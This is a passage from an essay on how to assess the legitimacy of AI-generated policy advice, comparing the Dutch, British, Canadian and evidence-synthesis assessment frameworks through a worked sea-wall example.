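A better approach is to divide the decision into parts and define the public for each part as the people it affects. An unsafe funeral in Sierra Leone could infect the next village, so a family had no right to decide alone whether to wash the body, but nobody outside the family had a comparable stake in who said the final prayer. Some decisions are harder to divide. In Wyoming, for example, cattle and prairie dogs eat the same grass, so a decision about one affects the other.

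Other decisions have no single local public. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere, which would spread far beyond the country that released them and could affect rainfall differently in different regions. In 2021 researchers at Harvard planned to test a balloon for such experiments over northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology posed risks to the whole world. The project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

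The Saami had a strong claim to a say in a test above their land. But even if they had agreed to it, their consent could not have covered farmers in India who depend on the monsoon. For a decision on that scale, advisers would have to answer to many publics at once, probably through governments and an international body that no voter can remove. Local accuracy would matter just as much, because a farmer needs to know what would happen to the rain in one district, and global climate models are least reliable for predictions that local.

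## Judging advice before it is used

The council in the coastal town has to decide whether to rely on a report before it knows how residents will react to the decision or how far the sea will rise. It can inspect how officials produced the report: who wrote the model's instructions, which options the model compared and who had a chance to object. It can also ask a sample of residents how they would react. But it won't learn whether people accept the decision or whether the advice helped until it has acted.

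In *Defining and assessing research quality in a transdisciplinary context*, Belcher, Rasmussen and colleagues (2016) addressed a similar problem, how to judge research that academics carry out with people outside universities. They searched more than 19,000 titles, selected 38 articles on the subject, and sorted the ideas into criteria under four headings: relevance, credibility, legitimacy and effectiveness. A reviewer gives a project 2 points for fully satisfying a criterion, 1 for partly satisfying it and 0 for failing.

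Reviewers can apply most of the criteria at any stage, judging a proposal by what the researchers intend to do and a finished project by what they did. For effectiveness, however, they can assess only the research's potential to change something until afterwards, when they can look for evidence that it did. *Advancing Relevance, Credibility, Legitimacy, and Effectiveness as a Heuristic for Local-Parallel Scenarios* adopts the same definitions for local climate planning but leaves effectiveness out of any assessment before use.

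Advice that nobody has acted on yet falls between a proposal and a finished project. Its makers have already chosen the evidence and finished any consultation, so an assessor can ask for records of what they did instead of relying on their good intentions. But the advice's effects are still only potential.

Belcher and colleagues assess legitimacy by asking whether researchers disclosed their funding and possible biases, agreed on roles, included a range of people and followed ethical standards. A reviewer can check all of this in documents written by the researchers. But Belcher and colleagues define legitimacy as whether users perceive the process as fair, and the documents are a poor guide to that because a project could get full marks even if its participants felt ignored.

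They tried the framework on completed master's theses and found it usable. This is weak evidence that it works on proposals, and no evidence that it predicts which advice people will accept. In an updated version, the Sustainability Research Effectiveness Program (2024) recommends that planners use the criteria mainly to guide their thinking, and that evaluators use them as a full set of standards for judging results.

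### The Dutch guidance on uncertainty

In January 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a statistician at the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), publicly accused the institute of basing its environmental reports on computer models that nobody had properly checked against measurements. The institute suspended de Kwaadsteniet. Newspapers covered the affair for weeks, and members of parliament demanded explanations. According to RIVM, outsiders reviewed its main models that year, and participants at an October meeting discussed how scientists and policymakers communicate about uncertainty.

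The lasting result was a set of checklists, *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2003). A project team answers questions about how it has framed the problem, who has a stake in it, which indicators it has chosen, how good the available knowledge is, which uncertainties matter and how it will report them. A short questionnaire shows which of these subjects need more detailed questions. *Towards guidance in Assessing* explains that the guidance had to cover the entire assessment because errors in a model's output are only one source of uncertainty.

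The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency also developed a method for finding assumptions that depend on values. Analysts and stakeholders list the assumptions in a calculation and score each one, for example on how plausible it is, whether other people would have chosen differently and how much it affects the result. An assumption that scores badly and has a large effect is a weak link. The agency tested the method on two indicators from one of its reports, the length of the growing season and the deaths and emergency hospital admissions caused by ozone, and found weak links in both. In the coastal town, analysts and stakeholders using the method would quickly pick out the assumption that home and community are worth nothing, because many residents would reject it and any value above 5 million changes the recommendation.

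It is less clear how much the guidance changed the agency's work. In 2011 Arthur Petersen and colleagues, some of whom worked at the agency, concluded that it had become more open to ways of working other than expert calculation, but that this change was still at an early stage. The guidance also did not prevent ordinary mistakes, since a checklist about uncertainty is unlikely to catch a wrong number that everybody feels sure of. The IPCC's 2007 assessment stated that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, a claim the agency had supplied. The correct figure was 26%, and a further 29% was at risk of flooding from rivers.

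### Britain's AQuA Book

In 2012 the British government cancelled the award of a major rail franchise after finding errors in its officials' calculations. It then reviewed its models and published a handbook on checking analysis. The current edition, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), also covers AI.

The handbook divides the work among four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. On a quick job one person may take several roles, but nobody may be both analyst and assurer. An official who gets a report from a language model is presumably acting as the analyst, so a colleague would have to check it.

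Analysts should keep a log of each assumption, its estimated effect and reliability, who made it and why, and who signed it off. For AI and other models whose workings people can't inspect, the handbook puts more weight on having subject experts test the outputs. Finished analysis should have either a plan for regular review or a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it.

The people a policy affects have a small role in this process. The handbook's definition of good analysis includes being "accepted by its commissioners" but doesn't mention acceptance by anyone else. Analysts should balance the views of different stakeholders, and a large effect on the public may justify more checking. Departments should publish a list of their most important models at least once a year, but they may leave out models for policies still under development. Residents may therefore be unable to find out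 about a model when an objection would be most useful.

The Government Analysis Function includes a failure among its examples. The Department for Education made a serious error in schools' funding allocations for 2024–25, and its quality checks missed it. The department then investigated and published an independent review, which praised the team for its openness. The procedure may still have helped people trace the error. Nobody appears to have compared how often departments made such errors before and after the handbook came out.

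### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a benefit. They fill it in when design begins and again before launch, then publish the final results. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and 41 questions about measures to reduce risk carry up to 75. The total puts the system on one of four levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards.

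A department that earns at least 80% of the 75 points may deduct 15% from its risk score. Consultation accounts for only 10 of these points. A department could earn none of them, collect the other 65 and still reach

$$\frac{65}{75} \approx 87\%.$$

With a risk score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, the project would be on the third level, "high impact". The deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the project on the second level. Its safeguards could then become lighter, although the department had earned no points for consulting anyone. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which on a risk question would make the system look safer.

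Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies even if an official makes the final decision, so it covers some AI-generated advice. But it would not cover advice on whether to build a sea wall, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits it to decisions about particular people or businesses. The guide only suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily when AI supports policy decisions.

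Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reported that federal agencies for employment and transport, the veterans' department and the national police had used the questionnaire, and that its designers had revised its criteria. A consultation draft, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the remaining problems. The use of the questionnaire and the government's efforts to improve it do not show that people affected by the decisions found them fairer.

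### Evidence reviews and simulations

Health researchers have their own guidance, RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). In 2025 Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, and three similar organisations issued a joint statement supporting it. Authors who use AI remain responsible for the whole review. They have to keep people in charge, report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement, and show that AI won't weaken the review's methods.

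A test can show a fair amount about one tool. If a program finds all 60 relevant papers in a representative test set, its true miss rate is probably below 5%, because a program that missed 5% would find all 60 only about one time in twenty:

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.05.$$

The test would not measure whether patients agreed with the review's question. RAISE is also too recent for anyone to know whether it improves reviews.

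Disclosure rules depend on someone keeping track of AI use. On Think Tanks' *Building AI trust infrastructure for think tank research* (2026), which is mainly about China, warns that managers may not know which projects use AI or which judgements it influenced. It recommends logging AI use at key steps and deciding in advance which tasks need human review.

For simulated populations, Luo and colleagues propose that developers publish a report saying who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that validation was enough, who should interpret the results, and how earlier users fared. The last item makes the report unusual, because it lets people making a decision learn from earlier ones. But a new simulation has no earlier users, and the proposal does not set a standard that a simulation must meet. The proposal comes from a workshop paper, which does not report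 any trial of it.

| Instrument | Who judges | What it asks about legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria of Belcher and colleagues | A reviewer who reads the documents | Interests, roles, inclusion and ethics |
| Dutch guidance | The agency's project team | Who has a stake; which assumptions depend on values |
| AQuA Book | Assurer, approver and commissioner | Whether analysts balanced different views |
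| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The department that wants the system | Whom it consulted; how people can challenge a decision |
| RAISE | The review's authors and publisher | Whether readers know how the authors used AI |
| Simulation report | The developer | Whom the developer consulted |

Only the first has a separate heading for legitimacy. None of them seems to require asking the people affected whether they consider the advice legitimate.

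### An illustrative assessment

An assessment for AI-generated advice could combine parts of these instruments with the four properties. The version here is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It starts with two thresholds:

- Credibility: can someone who had no part in the advice trace its sources and reproduce its figures?
- Salience: does the advice address the decision actually on the agenda, in time to affect it?

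Advice that fails either one goes no further, however fair its procedure. An assessor then looks for something observable under each property:

- Revisability: when somebody submits a correction, does a named official answer by a fixed date, and does any new version appear beside the old one?
- Debatability: can residents who reject an assumption find it, change it and see the new result?
- Co-production: did people affected by the decision add or remove an option or a criterion before the final analysis?
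- Locality: did someone check the main claims against local measurements and local experience, and can local people hold somebody to account for using the advice?

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. "Use" means the council may cite the recommendation as a reason for its decision, and it requires the advice to pass both thresholds and receive four positive answers. "Restricted use" means the advice passed both thresholds but failed on at least one property, so the council may rely on its findings but has to reach its own recommendation. "No use" means the advice failed a threshold, or it failed on a property and its findings cannot be separated from its value judgements, as with a single score for "overall community benefit" computed inside a model.

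Assessors can answer some of these questions by running tests. For debatability, they could give the report to 20 randomly chosen residents, with an hour and someone to help with the spreadsheet, and decide beforehand that at least 12 must succeed. A sample of 20 is enough to identify a very poor report, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many residents could succeed. If 14 do, the share for the whole town could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

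### Assessing the wall report

Suppose an official asks an AI model to compare the town's three options, and the model recommends the wall because it has the smallest maximum regret. The report reaches the council six weeks before the vote.

| Test | What the assessors find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | An outside engineer traces the sources and reproduces the costs | Pass |
| Salience | The report covers the options on the agenda, in time for the vote | Pass |
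| Revisability | The official kept the model's instructions, but nobody handles corrections | No |
| Debatability | Only 3 of 20 residents notice that home and community are missing | No |
| Co-production | The official chose the options and criteria alone | No |
| Locality | The sea-level data come from the harbour, but nobody asked about the beach | No |

The costs can be understood without the recommendation, so the verdict is restricted use. The council may rely on the cost table, but it may not tell residents that "the analysis" favours a wall.

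Six weeks is enough to repair much of this. The council names an official to handle corrections and holds a meeting at which residents add two criteria, the beach and the loss of home and community. Let $b$ be the value of the beach that the wall would destroy and $v$ the value of the community that relocation would break up, both in millions. The wall's maximum regret rises from 20 to $20 + b$. That of stages falls from 25 to $25 - v$, as long as $v$ is no more than $10 + b$. Stages therefore has the smaller maximum regret when

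$$25 - v < 20 + b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad b + v > 5.$$

Stages is still the better option for larger values of $v$. Under this rule, a resident who values the beach and the community at 3 million each should now prefer stages, although neither value would be enough alone.

The revised report recommends the wall if the losses of the beach and the community together come to less than 5 million, and the staged option if they come to more. If the report also passes a second trial with residents, and officials have responded to the corrections on time, the verdict becomes "use". The council could still vote for the wall, but it would have to say openly that it values the beach and the community together at less than 5 million, or that it rejects the rule.

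### Are all four necessary, and are they enough?

The revised report could get positive answers to all four questions and still be illegitimate. If a sea-wall company had secretly paid the official who wrote the model's instructions, residents would have good reason to reject the report, but the four questions would not have revealed the payment. The criteria of Belcher and colleagues cover funding and conflicts of interest, so an assessment based on the four properties should include a question about them too. A fair procedure can also produce an unjust recommendation. For example, most residents might agree, after a full debate, to save money by leaving the one street of rented houses unprotected.

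Advice also doesn't always need every property. People accept hurricane forecasts they didn't help make, because they mostly agree on what the forecasts are for. Locality hardly matters to advice on a national discount rate. Nicholas Stern's advice on climate change wasn't co-produced with the public, but economists could replace the discount rate and show how the conclusions changed, which partly served the same purpose as co-production.

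Debatability is probably the hardest to do without in a contested decision. A resident who can find and change the assumptions may discover that an option is missing or that a figure comes from the wrong coast. But the café owners could not have changed assumptions about a beach that wasn't in the model, so debatability also depends on somebody having asked the right people.

Requiring all four properties for full use is therefore too strict as a general rule. Many of the AQuA Book's recommendations apply on a "comply or explain" basis, which is a workable compromise. An assessor could let a department skip a property if the department published its reason, which residents could then challenge.

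### When the properties conflict

Frequent revision can make debate harder. An AI model can produce five versions in a morning, so an objector who spends two weekends on version three may find that officials have moved on to version five. The council can freeze one version during the comment period and save corrections for the next.

Revision can also undo an agreement. If residents spend a year choosing criteria with the experts and an official then changes one because of a new study, the criteria are more up to date but no longer what the residents agreed to. Calling everyone back for each change would be unworkable. The group could decide at the start which changes officials may make alone, such as a new sea-level reading, and which the group must decide, such as a new value for the beach.

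People who helped make a report may defend it against everyone who didn't, and may tell a newcomer who objects that it is too late. Local knowledge can also be hard for outsiders to check. For example, a fishing family may be willing to tell an engineer where the seabed shifts but not to publish its best fishing grounds. An independent person whom both sides trust could look at the evidence in private, though this would make the debate less open.

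Emergencies make these conflicts worse because time is short. If infections double every three days, 1,000 new cases a day become

$$1{,}000 \times 2^{6/3} = 4{,}000$$

during a six-day consultation. The Government Analysis Function accepts that the need for urgent analysis may outweigh the risk of poor quality. Some of the four properties cost little time, however. A health department can publish its main assumptions on the day it acts, telephone a few local doctors, and set a date on which the advice expires. Co-production can mostly wait, unless the department did some of it before the epidemic.

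Consultation that is postponed can easily end up never happening. The ban on moving sheep in Cumbria, meant to last about three weeks, went on for almost 26 years on some farms. An expiry date would have helped only if renewing the ban had required a new assessment that covered questions officials had skipped in the rush, such as whether the limit on radioactivity still made sense. Governments may also be tempted to call ordinary decisions emergencies. It would be safer to define beforehand what counts as an emergency, and to give someone outside the department the power to end the shortcut.

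### Box-ticking

Any assessment can become paperwork that leaves the advice unchanged, as officials learn which answers pass and consultants sell model answers. AI makes the paperwork easier, since a language model can fill in a 106-question questionnaire in a minute or two, in the tone that assessors like. Abiri describes technology companies that have set up appeals and court-like review boards. These can make the companies' decisions less arbitrary, but they don't give the public a part in writing the rules.

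*Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a fault that is hard to find with a form. Child welfare workers had to judge whether a child was in immediate danger, while their AI tool predicted whether the child would be placed outside the home in the long term. Even a perfect prediction would not have answered the workers' question. The paper proposes that workers, policymakers, developers and community members discuss a tool before anyone designs it, but it leaves open how to make organisations act on the results of these discussions when they have reasons to ignore them.

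Trials are harder to fake than forms. It takes more than good prose to get 12 of 20 residents to change an assumption successfully. The assessors need testing too. The UK's energy department trains staff with a model that someone has deliberately sabotaged, and a council could likewise slip a report with a hidden value judgement into the assessors' pile. If each assessor has a 50% chance of spotting it, three who work separately have a chance of

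$$1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$$

that at least one will. Three people who learned the job from the same checklist would probably do worse, because they would tend to miss the same things. None of this helps if the council ignores a verdict it dislikes, so it should at least have to publish the verdict before it votes.

### Who appoints the assessors

A council that wants to build a wall can appoint assessors who share that preference. The AQuA Book separates the assurer from the analyst, but both may work for the department that commissioned the analysis. In Canada, departments score their own systems, though some systems also need peer review. Luo and colleagues call for independent validation of simulations, which would be stricter than either approach.

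Letting the opponents choose would only reverse the bias. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. A council could do the same with supporters and opponents of the wall. But a contested decision often has more than two sides, and tenants may have no organisation to name an assessor for them. A national audit body could supply the third assessor, or a lottery could add a few residents. Abiri also wants reviewers to have published timetables, access to what they need, and the power to correct a faulty rule as well as a single result.

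Small towns can't afford this for every report, and most reports don't warrant it. One assessor from a neighbouring council may be enough for a parking scheme. A second AI model could cheaply check the arithmetic and references, but it would have only the officials' written account of the consultation. If officials claimed that residents chose the criteria, someone would have to confirm that with the residents.

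### Publics that form late

Many people notice a plan only when it is about to affect them. The philosopher John Dewey argued in 1927 that publics form around the consequences of what other people do. Those consequences may be hard to see before a decision is made. For example, a dozen people might come to a meeting about "coastal defence options", but hundreds might come once there is a fence across the beach. An assessor who surveyed opinion before the fence went up would have measured the views of people who hadn't yet thought about the plan.

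This is the strongest reason to doubt any verdict reached beforehand, but a council can show people the consequences earlier. In Switzerland, people applying for a building permit usually have to mark the building's outline on the site with poles, so that neighbours can see its height while they can still object. The town could put a row of poles along the beach for a month, with a rope at the height of the wall, and write to every household whose view, street or business would change. It could also announce a provisional decision and wait eight weeks before signing a contract.

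Some people will still be missing, including children and anyone who moves to the town later. The council therefore needs a second assessment after the decision, to find out whether residents think the process was fair, whether anyone has gone to court and whether officials used the advice as the assessors allowed. This second assessment will be more informative if the assessors write down their expectations before the vote, for example that 70% of the people living beside the wall will call the process fair a year later. A wrong prediction in one town could be bad luck. But if residents across many towns were no happier with advice that had passed the first assessment than with advice that had failed it, councils could no longer use that assessment to predict how people will react.
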